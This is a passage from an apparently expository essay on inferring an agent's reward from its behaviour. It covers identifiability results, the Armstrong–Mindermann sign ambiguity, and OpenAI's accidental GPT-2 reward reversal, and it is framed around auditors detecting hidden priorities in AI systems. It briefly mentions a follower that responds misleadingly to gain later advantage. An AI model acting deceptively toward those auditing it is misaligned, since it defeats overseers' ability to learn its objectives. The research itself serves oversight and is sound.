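Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity harmless for a given use if every reward function that still fits the data gives the same result in that use. Someone who wants a new agent to behave optimally in the same environment can tolerate almost all the ambiguity in the table, including potential shaping. The main exception is the ambiguity left by data from a judge who never makes mistakes, because that data gives only the order of outcomes, which isn't enough for choosing between gambles.

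Using a learned reward in a new environment is riskier. Suppose an action leads to a quiet street or a camera street with equal probability. A reward of 0 for the quiet street and −10 for the camera street has the same average as −5 for each, so both lead to the same behaviour. If roadworks then make the action always lead to the camera street, the first reward gives −10 and the second −5. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the dynamics change. Their result requires a reward that can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself, and doesn't hold for simpler kinds of reward. An auditor needs more information to work out what an agent would do in unfamiliar conditions, or how much it cares about something, than to predict its next ordinary trip.

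### Choosing a test that separates the candidates

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity comes from zero rewards, scales and constants, and no experiment can remove it. Apart from the zero reward, these are only different ways of writing the same preferences. The rest is *experimental* ambiguity, which exists because the agent has not yet faced a situation in which the candidate reward functions would lead to different choices.

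The stated and camera-averse rewards for the route agent differ in this second way. Both rank A highest among the earlier options, but they can favour different routes when the options change.

| Route | Minutes saved (m) | Cameras (c) | Stated reward, m | Camera-averse reward, m − 5c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| E | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A time-saver takes D, and a camera-averse agent takes E. If both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the time-saver would take E by mistake less than 2 per cent of the time. An auditor who initially gave camera aversion a 10 per cent probability would raise it to about 86 per cent after seeing the agent take E once. On the earlier menu, a hundred trips raised that probability from 10 per cent to only 41 per cent.

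Suppose the agent is a perfect optimiser with some reward of the form w₁m + w₂c. Even without choosing between two named candidates, we can tell from the two menus together that w₂, the weight on cameras, must be negative unless both weights are zero. Taking A over B requires 4w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0, and taking E over D requires 4w₁ + 2w₂ ≤ 0. If w₂ were positive, the first inequality would make w₁ positive and the second would make it negative. If w₂ were zero, w₁ would have to be zero too. But the choices don't show that the agent gives saving time a positive weight, since an agent with weights (−1, −5) would also take A and then E. Offering it two camera-free routes of different speeds would show whether it does.

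The choices also don't show how strong the aversion is. If the agent values time, taking E means that avoiding a camera is worth at least two minutes to it. The auditor can find the exact figure by repeatedly offering a camera-free route against a faster one with a single camera, adjusting the time difference after each answer. If the figure lies between 0 and 16 minutes, four such choices narrow it to within a minute.

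Amin and Singh use the same kind of search for an experimenter who can choose an environment's transitions. The experimenter pairs the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. One experiment can test every pair at once, so each round halves the candidates for the best state. Similar rounds find the worst state. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, which shows where that state falls on the scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, fewer than 30 are enough.

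Amin and Singh don't think real experimenters have this much power, so they also consider one who must choose from a fixed list of environments. This experimenter picks the environment that would rule out the most candidates in the worst case. They prove that the number of tests this takes is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. They then simulated an agent in a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could build walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings misjudged some square's reward by more than 5, while repeated mazes made the rewards much easier to recover. Amin and Singh, with Nan Jiang, extended the approach in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which uses several tasks to learn rewards that carry over to new ones.

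An auditor who can query an AI system may come closer to being the all-powerful experimenter than a psychologist with a maze does, because hypothetical choices between routes are easy to write. Inferring the system's objective from its answers then assumes that it treats hypothetical choices the same way as choices on real trips.

### Different worlds and different discount rates

Menus work well for single decisions. When actions have later consequences, the observer has to separate immediate rewards from future ones. One way is to watch agents with the same reward in different conditions. In the two-street world, no amount of data from the first agent could separate the rewards in the table, but they give different predictions for a second agent that has the same reward as the first and is less patient, with γ = 0.5. This agent heads for the quiet street 80 per cent of the time if the top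 row is right, as the first agent did, 68 per cent if the middle row is right, and 35 per cent if the bottom row is right.

Cao and colleagues prove that two agents with different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an added constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "sufficiently different" into a condition that a computer can check. Each agent has its own unknown value function, which makes 2N unknown numbers for N states. For every state and action, the two agents' policies must imply the same reward, and this gives one equation. The condition concerns the matrix of these equations, in which each action a contributes a block of N rows:

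[ I − γPₐ | I − γ′P′ₐ ]

Here Pₐ and P′ₐ are the transition tables for the two agents, and γ and γ′ are their discount rates. The reward is identifiable up to an added constant if and only if the whole matrix has rank 2N − 1. The equations then determine everything except that constant, which no observation of policies can determine. The condition extends to three or more agents.

Rolland and colleagues checked the condition on 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states, and it held every time. It also held in a grid of 100 squares where the two agents differed only in how often their moves went wrong. However, the rank of a matrix is very sensitive to small errors, and observers usually estimate transition tables from data. Two environments that barely differ may satisfy the exact condition and still be useless in practice. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter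 test that allows for estimation error.

Sometimes no number of agents is enough to identify the reward. Suppose the route agent gets 10 extra points whenever it rains. It can't influence the weather, so the bonus never affects its choices, whatever environment the observer puts the agent in. Rolland and colleagues prove that any such outside variable makes the reward unidentifiable. The rain bonus isn't a hidden priority as defined here, because it affects no choice, but it still prevents the observer from recovering the reward exactly.

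Predicting behaviour requires less information than recovering the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that the agents already observed are enough to predict behaviour in a new environment if watching another agent there wouldn't narrow the set of possible rewards further. In a grid with random winds, which the agent couldn't control, the reward was never identifiable. But after watching four agents under different winds, the researchers could train an optimal agent for any other pattern of wind.

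Restricting the form of the reward also helps identify it. In a model of a company deciding how much to invest, two environments left the reward undetermined because productivity varied for outside reasons. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, they recovered all three weights exactly. As with the taxi drivers, the result depends on the list of quantities being complete.

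A deadline can replace a second environment. Near the end of a task, the agent has less future to consider, so immediate rewards have more influence on its choices. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer who watches the policy change as the deadline approaches can determine the reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that the reward doesn't change over time, that the observer knows the final payoff, and that the agent's actions let it divide its time among the states in enough different ways.

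### When a worst-case choice is good enough

An observer may have to act before narrowing the set of possible rewards to one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that most existing methods handle this badly because they pick one reward from the set more or less arbitrarily and treat it as the true one, without estimating how bad a mistake would be. Skalse and colleagues' approach can show whether the remaining ambiguity might matter for a user's purpose, but not how much.

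Lazzati and Metelli instead ask the user to define a loss for the task, such as how far the answer is from the truth. For every possible answer, they find the reward in the set that would make the loss largest. They then choose the answer whose worst-case loss is smallest, and call this loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for that task.

Suppose the route agent values time, and its choices so far show that avoiding a camera is worth between 2 and 8 minutes to it. E is at least as good as D for every figure in that range, so choosing E on the agent's behalf has a worst-case loss of zero and requires no further testing. However, the strength of the agent's preference for E could be anything from 0 to 12 minutes. The safest estimate is 6 minutes, which could be off by 6. Narrowing the range to between 4 and 6 minutes per camera would cut the worst possible error to 2 minutes.

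The worst-case choice is good enough if the user can accept its largest possible loss. If not, Lazzati and Metelli say, the user must collect more data or settle for a weaker guarantee. Any guarantee also requires the true reward to be in the set. If the agent also avoids tolls and no reward in the set accounts for them, the calculated loss could be far too low.

A reward function that works well for choosing actions may also describe the agent poorly. Lazzati and Metelli note that the safest reward function to return may not be one of those that explain the behaviour. If the agent either ignores cameras or values avoiding each one at 5 minutes, the safest single figure is 2.5, which is wrong in both cases. An auditor asking whether a hidden priority exists should report both possibilities. Lazzati and Metelli also give an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for judging how strongly an agent prefers one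 policy to another. It has guarantees about the data and computation it needs, but they have tried it only in a proof-of-concept experiment.

### Agents that respond to each other

When agents respond to each other, an observer who watches them only in a settled situation may miss differences in what they value. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it. One of their examples is a ranger patrolling against poachers. In such a case, one poacher might gain 10 from visiting a site with no ranger and lose 10 if a ranger is there, while another gains or loses only 1. If rangers patrol the site half the time, its average value to both poachers is zero, and they visit it equally often. If patrols rise to 80 per cent, the average falls to −6 for the first poacher and −0.6 for the second,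 and they no longer visit equally often.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, a leader who sticks to one policy can't be sure of finding a good strategy, even with unlimited observations of the follower. The leader doesn't need the follower's exact reward, only one that predicts how the follower would respond to other policies. They therefore propose that the leader keep changing its policy, each time choosing one whose responses will be most informative about the rewards that matter for its decision. The loss from the resulting strategy shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of interactions, so halving the loss takes about four times as many interactions. No method can improve on this rate in the hardest games, apart from logarithmic factors. In simulated games and a simulated wildlife reserve, actively choosing policies improved both the reward estimates and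 the leader's strategies.

The guarantee covers followers whose rewards are weighted sums of known features and who respond to each policy according to their actual preferences, apart from random mistakes. The method does not account for a follower that sees what the leader is doing and responds misleadingly now to get easier patrols later.

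## Why behaviour does not fix the sign of a reward

All the methods so far assume that the agent tends to pick better options over worse ones. Without that assumption, the route agent's choices don't show whether it likes or dislikes cameras. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer about a person's reward function without knowing how rational the person is. Their observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so watching for longer would add nothing. The observer must then split the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call any such pair *compatible* with the policy.

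Every planner has a negative, which they define by

−p(R) = p(−R)

The negative planner, −p, flips the sign of the reward and then does what p would do with the flipped reward, so if p always takes the best option, −p always takes the worst. Giving −R to −p flips the sign twice, so (−p)(−R) = p(R), and the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same policy. For the route agent, the two rewards score the earlier routes as follows.

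| Menu | Route | m − 5c | 5c − m |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 10 | −10 |
| First | B | 1 | −1 |
| First | C | −13 | 13 |
| Second | D | 0 | 0 |
| Second | E | 6 | −6 |

A maximiser of m − 5c takes A from the first menu and E from the second. So does a minimiser of 5c − m, an agent whose reward favours slow roads full of cameras but which always picks the route with the lowest reward. The choice between D and E was informative earlier because a time-saver and a camera-averse agent would choose differently. But the maximiser and the minimiser agree on every possible menu and every road network, so no choice of route can distinguish them.

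The agent's mistakes don't reveal the sign of its reward either. Negating a Boltzmann-rational planner makes its β negative, so it chooses worse options more often. The maximum-entropy weights from the earlier 100 trips, 0.20 per minute and −0.71 per camera, therefore fit exactly as well as weights of −0.20 and 0.71 with β at −1. Each trip has the same probability under both descriptions, so a Bayesian auditor who starts out thinking the first is 99 times likelier than the second will still think so after a million trips.

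### Any reward fits any policy

A reversed reward is only one of the rewards that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in their first theorem that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. An observer could therefore claim that the route agent values toll booths but never visits one because its planner ignores its reward.

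They call three extreme pairs degenerate. In the table, R_π gives a reward of 1 for the action the agent takes in each state and 0 for every other action.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | It wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π | It wants to do exactly what it does, and never errs |
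| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | It wants to do anything except what it does, and always fails |

Someone who wanted to help the agent would get nowhere with any of these. Maximising R_π, for example, just copies the agent, mistakes included.

A less extreme pair is more worrying for an auditor. Suppose the route agent's reward is m, as its makers state, but its planner wrongly expects each camera to add five minutes to the trip. It will choose the same routes as a perfect maximiser of m − 5c. Both agents have a hidden priority of avoiding cameras, but given accurate time estimates, the agent with the mistaken planner would stop avoiding them and the agent with the camera penalty would not.

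An observer can reduce Amin and Singh's experimental ambiguity by designing better tests. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the ambiguity between planners and rewards worse because better tests need not reduce it.

### The cost of guessing wrong

Suppose someone has to choose a route from the first menu for the agent, knowing only that the agent's reward is either m − 5c or 5c − m. Scores under m − 5c run from 10 to −13, so the worst possible loss is 23. A route that scores v under m − 5c loses 10 − v if that is the true reward, and 13 + v if the true reward is 5c − m. These losses add up to 23, so one of them must be at least 11.5. Tossing a coin between A and C gives an expected loss of 11.5 under either reward, and no other choice has a lower worst-case expected loss.

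Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved the general version in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They studied agents whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a household robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. If any error is possible, then for every true reward R with values between 0 and 1, another world with true reward 1 − R produces the same readings. Over t steps, a policy's total rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. Every policy therefore has a worst-case *regret*, meaning its shortfall from the best policy, of at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. Leaving the shower to bake cakes doesn't solve the robot's problem, because it can't rule out that the reward reading for cakes is the faulty one.

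Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to behaviour, treating the observed policy as a corrupted version of the best one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar bound for proportional regret. In its example, an agent doesn't know which of two states has the reward and can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value whichever state has it.

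These are worst-case results, and they depend on treating both signs as possible. An observer who could rule out 5c − m in the route example would take A and lose nothing.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A minimiser that always fails sounds more contrived than a maximiser that always succeeds, so Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, ought to rule out the minimiser. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object.

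By this measure, the minimiser is hardly more contrived than the maximiser. Adding two instructions turns a program for (p, R) into a program for (−p, −R). One flips the reward's sign, and the other makes the planner flip it back. For the route agent, even these may be unnecessary, because many programming languages have both argmax, which finds the option with the highest value, and argmin, which finds the option with the lowest. The expressions argmax(m − 5c) and argmin(5c − m) are equally long.

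The degenerate pairs also need only slightly more code than the simplest pair compatible with the policy π. Applying the simplest pair's planner to its reward gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into the indifferent planner or into R_π.

How much "slightly" is depends on the programming language. A language could use the single character 0 for the true pair and require a million characters for every other pair. To exclude such tricks, Armstrong and Mindermann define a *c-reasonable* language as one in which four conversions never lengthen the shortest description of a pair by more than c. Three of the conversions turn any pair into the degenerate pairs, and the fourth flips the signs of both planner and reward. They prove that in such a language, all three degenerate pairs are within c of the simplest compatible pair in description length, and (−p, −R) is within c of (p, R). The second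 bound holds in both directions because flipping the signs twice restores the original pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann give no figure for c, the constant in their theorem, and ask only that it feel "intuitively low enough". A reviewer of an earlier version of the paper objected that c could be large and asked for an upper limit. Its size matters because, in the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's probability, so a difference of 10 bits would make one pair 1,024 times as likely as another. However, the theorem doesn't establish which of (p, R) and (−p, −R) is shorter, so even a large gap could favour the wrong sign.

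Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not help much either. The greedy planner has to run π once for every available action to find the one that R_π rewards, but a planner that can read the reward's code could recognise R_π and run π just once. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still meet the requirement by dividing the possible situations into two groups and using the indifferent planner in one and the greedy planner in the other.

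### What remains a conjecture

The theorems show that some bad explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be, but not that the right one is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a "reasonable" pair, one that fits human judgements about what a person wants and where they go wrong, is not close to the minimum complexity. They say their support for this is mostly qualitative.

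Armstrong and Mindermann mainly argue that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of detail. Experiments have found that people will pay different amounts for the same goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, an effect called anchoring. A reasonable pair has to count this as a bias, but not count a willingness to pay more for better chocolate as one. It also has to give the size of the effect, which seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Some of this detail may not be in the policy. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and the same person may change their mind about which choice was rational. They add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

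This shows that a reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the alternatives. A person's behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that reproduces it may work by representing the person's goals and reasoning imperfectly towards them. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain this program to produce the policy, so the reasonable pair would be among the simplest. A reasonable pair also yields a detailed map of the person's errors. Storing this map takes almost no extra code if the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the right planner and reward, but takes more if it does not. Nobody has shown which of these is true of people.

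The sign problem remains whether or not the reasonable pair is the simplest, because negating the pair lengthens its description by at most c.

### Simplicity in physics

A related objection is that the argument would also imply that scientists can't infer physical laws. A physical theory combines laws with initial conditions to produce events, much as a planner combines with a reward to produce a policy. A degenerate theory could have laws that ignore the initial conditions and list everything that happens. If simplicity can't exclude degenerate pairs of planner and reward in psychology, it's not obvious why it should exclude degenerate theories in physics.

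One answer to the objection is that physicists mainly want predictions, which any theory that fits all the events gets right, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can already predict the person perfectly and still has to decide what the person wants. But physicists also ask what would have happened under different initial conditions, and a theory that only lists events gives useless answers to that question. The objection therefore has some force against the conjecture. However, it also assumes that simplicity works in science, which is disputed. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

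The reversed pair of planner and reward has a harmless counterpart in physics. Reversing the sign of every electric charge leaves the force between any two charges unchanged, because the force depends on their product. Physicists could choose the sign convention arbitrarily because they never take one charge's sign out of the theory and use it alone. But people who infer a reward function often intend to separate it from the agent's planner and give it to a better one. If they have the sign wrong, the new planner's greater skill will make it more effective at producing the worst outcome.

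### Is the sign only a label?

A chess program could score each position and pick the move with the highest score. A second program could negate the scores and pick the lowest. Suppose the second program runs on a computer that reverses the usual sign convention, so that the bit that normally marks a number as negative marks it as positive. The same wires can then carry the same signals as when the first program runs on an ordinary computer. If one physical process fits both descriptions, it seems there is no fact about whether the machine maximises a reward or minimises its negative.

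This may be right about the machine, but it doesn't let an observer determine the sign of the reward. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which we treat something as a rational agent in order to predict what it will do. According to the essay *preferences as an instinctive stance*, people instead ascribe preferences to find out what would satisfy someone. Both descriptions of the chess program predict the same moves, but they differ on whether winning would satisfy it.

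The objection does not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what a system will bring about. "This agent steers away from cameras" is true of both the maximiser of m − 5c and the minimiser of 5c − m. The auditor can write every reward as if the agent were maximising it, which makes the sign a convention, as it is for electric charge. But the sign matters when someone intends to serve the agent's preferences or correct its mistakes. Someone who mistook the minimiser of 5c − m for a bad maximiser, and corrected it, would send it down the slowest road with the most cameras.

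### Where ordinary methods get the sign

Inverse reinforcement learning determines the sign of the reward only by assuming that the agent maximises it. Ng and Russell's inequalities require the observed action to be at least as good as every alternative. An observer who assumed that the agent minimises reward would reverse each inequality and recover the opposite reward from the same data. The maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods fix the sign by assuming that β is positive.

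Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs of this kind *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation alone can't supply. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that no claim about what ought to be follows only from claims about what is. People still routinely judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share some normative assumptions, and they hope that researchers can find a minimal set to give a machine.

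An assumption that fixes the sign of a reward can be much weaker than perfect rationality. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning a task. In one version, the learner may start badly but eventually does about as well on average as the best fixed strategy would have done. In the other, its behaviour converges to a Boltzmann-rational policy. They prove guarantees for some inference methods under these assumptions and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases. Assuming that the learner improves fixes the sign, because an agent that gets better at R also gets worse at −R.

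Sometimes the observer can assume the reward and infer the planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a server in a game who earns 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. Because the reward is known, the server's choices are evidence of the server's beliefs. Similarly, if the route agent's makers knew that its reward depended only on travel time, they could infer from its detours that it overestimated the delay from cameras. But an auditor looking for a hidden priority can't assume that the stated reward is the true one.

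### Learning the planner from data

When the planner is unknown, a neural network might be able to learn it, including its biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They first assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This rules out planners that behave arbitrarily from one task to the next, but not the reversed pair, because a planner that consistently minimises −R fits every task as well as one that consistently maximises R. They therefore needed a second assumption and tested two candidates.

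One assumption was that the observer knows the true reward in some tasks. Shah and colleagues trained a network to imitate the planner on 7,000 small grid worlds with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The alternative assumption was that the person is close to optimal. For this, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together until they fitted the person's behaviour.

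The "people" were 12 simulated agents. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of them also made Boltzmann-style mistakes. To measure success, Shah and colleagues gave each inferred reward to an optimal planner and recorded how much of the maximum true reward the planner collected.

| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
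|---|---|
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start near optimal, then learn planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational agent | 79.7% |
| Assume an optimal agent | 67.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The bottom row shows that, without a normative assumption, the same method that reached 86.4 per cent from a near-optimal start recovered almost nothing useful. But this version was better at predicting behaviour. On new grids with the walls moved, it predicted the optimal agent's actions 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started near optimal. An auditor who judged the two versions by their predictions would therefore choose the one with the almost useless reward.

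This failure may not have been a simple change of sign. A reversal would presumably have sent the new planner to the worst squares, resulting in a heavy loss rather than a score near zero. The network may instead have learned to read rewards encoded in a way that an ordinary planner can't use.

Learning the planner made the inferred reward worse, even with a good assumption. For the optimal agent, an exact planning model recovered a reward worth 98.1 per cent of the maximum, while the network trained on known rewards recovered one worth 86.9 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

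*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) skips the planner and trains a network to go straight from behaviour to reward, using examples with known rewards. The method comes close to the best possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. In simulated robot tasks, it can learn even from very poor demonstrations, as long as they contain information about the goal. However, new behaviour must come from the same kind of agent as the training examples. A network trained only on agents that approach what they value could not recognise an agent that avoids what it values. So an observer can learn biases from data, but the sign of the reward still comes from the known rewards or from the assumption that the agent is nearly optimal.

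### When the agent is an AI system

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument treats people as black boxes, but an AI system's developers have its code and a record of its training, which can provide some of the information that behaviour can't. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a strong hand, and her opponent, Bob, has been playing confidently. She can call, which wins her the money if her hand is better, or fold and let Bob have it. She calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that his hand was better. The two rewards are exact negatives in this situation. If Alice were a program, its code could show which reward she had. The money-seeking version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half,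 while the flattering version would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half.

The code helps only if its labels are accurate. A variable called "chance of winning" might hold something else. The weights of a neural network have no labels, so an auditor of a language model would first have to work out what its internal quantities represent.

The training record is often more useful than behaviour for finding the sign of a reward. When developers train a system by reinforcement learning, they know which reward they used and whether the algorithm pushed it up or down. In a reward model, the human comparisons fix the sign, because training gives the preferred answer the higher score. Developers can also train similar systems on rewards they choose and see how each one behaves, which would give an auditor the kind of data that Shah and colleagues had to assume. The claim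 that an agent tends to maximise its reward is a normative assumption when applied to people, but for a trained system it is partly a fact about how developers built it.

Training records show what developers rewarded, but the finished policy may have learned something else. Suppose the records show that the route agent's developers rewarded it only for minutes saved, and it still avoids cameras. The records make it very unlikely that the agent prefers slow roads and fails to choose them. They don't show whether it acquired an aversion to cameras or a false belief that cameras cause delays. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this uncertainty about rewards and beliefs in AI systems. Behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world, which covers its rewards and its beliefs about how other things are connected. An observer may therefore be able to identify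 only a set of actions the agent might take once conditions change.

The developers could try to tell the two explanations apart by giving the agent accurate travel times for every route. If it stops avoiding cameras, a false belief probably caused the avoidance. If it still avoids them, an aversion becomes more likely, as long as the agent believed and used the figures.

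## What reversing an objective shows

If an auditor negates only an agent's reward, the agent starts choosing what it used to avoid, and these choices can reveal something about its priorities that its earlier choices didn't. Negating the planner as well leaves the agent's original behaviour unchanged.

An objective R and its reverse, −R, contain the same information, so anyone who knows the score of every option can find the worst one without reversing anything. Most observers see only what the agent chose, which is usually at or near the top of its ranking. Reversing the objective can also show them the option at the bottom. With ten options, knowing the best one leaves 362,880 possible orders for the rest, and knowing the worst one as well leaves 40,320. With three options, the best and the worst together fix the whole order. With two, reversal adds nothing, because the worse option is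 the one the agent didn't take.

### A menu that separates the candidates

Suppose the route agent can take route A from the first menu or one of two new routes, F and G.

| Route | Minutes saved (m) | Cameras (c) | Stated reward, m | Camera-averse reward, m − 5c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| F | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| G | 4 | 3 | 4 | −11 |

A perfect optimiser would choose route A under either reward, so its choice doesn't show whether it is averse to cameras. When the rewards are reversed, it would choose F, the slowest route, under the stated reward and G under the camera-averse reward.

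An agent that makes mistakes would eventually reveal its priorities without reversal, but only slowly. If it is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, a time-saver takes G by mistake on about 0.25 per cent of trips, and a camera-averse agent takes it on about one trip in a billion. An auditor would have to watch about 1,200 trips for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a time-saver take G at least once. With the reward reversed, the time-saver takes G 12 per cent of the time and the camera-averse agent takes it almost every time. An auditor who starts with a 10 per cent probability of camera aversion would raise it to about 68 per cent after seeing 1,200 ordinary trips, all on route A. Seeing the agent take G on two trips with the reward reversed would raise it from 10 per cent to about 89 per cent.

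Reversal would not help with the first route menu, because the slowest route there also had the most cameras and so scores highest under both reversed rewards. The test works only if a different option scores lowest under each candidate reward.

An auditor who can remove options from the menu may not need reversal. With A removed, a time-saving agent usually takes G and a camera-averse agent takes F, and the odds are the same as in the reversed test. Reversal is more useful when nobody can remove the good options. For example, someone who asks a language model a question can't first rule out every good answer it might give.

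### Keeping the same ranking

All of this assumes that the reversed agent uses the original agent's ranking in reverse order. An auditor can ensure this by negating a score they can read, but not by telling an agent to pick the worst option.

Suppose the route agent is camera-averse and its makers tell it to find the slowest route. It might reverse only the part of its reward that the instruction mentions, making its reward −m − 5c. Route A then scores −10, F scores −2 and G scores −19. The agent takes F, just as one that cared only about saving time would, so the auditor wrongly concludes that it doesn't care about cameras.

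A different set of routes would reveal this. Suppose one route saves two minutes and passes one camera, while another saves four minutes and passes none. If the agent has fully reversed either reward, it takes the first route. If it has reversed only the minutes, it takes the second, faster route, even though its makers asked for the slowest. That choice shows that its aversion to cameras has survived the instruction.

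### Behaviour that survives reversal

Behaviour that survives a reversal is usually much weaker evidence of what an agent ultimately wants than behaviour that changes, because some behaviour helps with almost any goal, including the opposite one.

Suppose an agent reaches a fork. The left road leads to one destination, and the right road leads to a junction with a choice of two others. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three destinations. The 10 is on the right in four of them, so a maximiser turns right in four cases. The 0 is also on the right in four of them, so a minimiser turns right equally often. A Boltzmann-rational agent is also more likely to turn right than left in four of the six cases.

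The tendency gets stronger as the right road leads to more destinations. With nine destinations on the right and one on the left, all with different rewards, the agent turns right both before and after reversal in 80 per cent of the possible orderings. The exceptions are those where the left destination is the best or the worst of the ten. An auditor who saw the agent turn right both times might report that it likes turning right, even though most goals would have produced the same two turns. Similarly, a character in the game Pac-Man has to stay alive to reach most of the places it could end up, whether the original reward or the reversed one makes those places attractive.

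The count treats every assignment of rewards alike, whereas training may favour some rewards over others. It also doesn't rule out that the behaviour that survives reversal is the agent's goal. Suppose the agent can set a switch to 1 or −1, and its reward is the switch setting multiplied by the minutes saved. It sets the switch to 1 and takes the fastest route. After the reward is reversed, it sets the switch to −1 and still takes the fastest route. A designer who feared a sign error might choose such a reward on purpose. An auditor who dismissed all behaviour that survived reversal would then dismiss saving time, which is what the agent was built to do.

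### A sign error at OpenAI

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how OpenAI once reversed a reward by accident. They were fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model. In one of their tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a positive tone. After fitting a reward model to labellers' choices of the best of four continuations, the researchers trained GPT-2 to maximise

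R(x, y) = r(x, y) − κ log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

Here x is the passage, y is the continuation, r is the reward model's score, ρ is the original language model and π is the model being trained. Ziegler and colleagues write β for κ. The second term is, on average, κ times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far π has moved from ρ. The labellers judged style, and the researchers relied on this penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

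A code change then introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. According to Ziegler and colleagues, this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Their account makes sense if the first flip applied to the full reward R, including the KL penalty, and the second restored the penalty's original sign.

| What flips | What training maximises | What the model learns to write |
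|---|---|---|
| Nothing | r − κ·KL | Natural text with a high score |
| The whole of R | −r + κ·KL | Low-scoring text that the original model would almost never write |
| The whole of R, then the KL penalty again | −r − κ·KL | Natural text with a low score |

The bug put the model in the bottom row. The best policy there is proportional to ρ(y | x) exp(−r(x, y)/κ), while the correct one is proportional to ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/κ). Both use the same starting language model and scores, and differ only in the sign of the exponent. The bug therefore came close to meeting the condition for a clean reversal.

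With its objective reversed, the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, rather than gloomy text, however innocent the passage it had to continue. The labellers had instructions to give explicit text very low ratings. The correctly trained model's output would have seemed positive and inoffensive, so a reader could not have told from it that explicit text ranked below everything else. The reversal made this priority obvious, even to someone who knew only that the task was to write in a positive tone.

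OpenAI had written the rule, so the bug confirmed something OpenAI already knew. It was also a single accidental run that nobody compared with other settings. The run exposed the worst *natural* text, since the KL penalty kept the model away from gibberish that might have scored even lower. The researchers slept through the training and found the problem only afterwards. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), suggests that any labeller should have been able to halt the training, much as workers can stop a Toyota production line.

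### The highest- and lowest-scoring words

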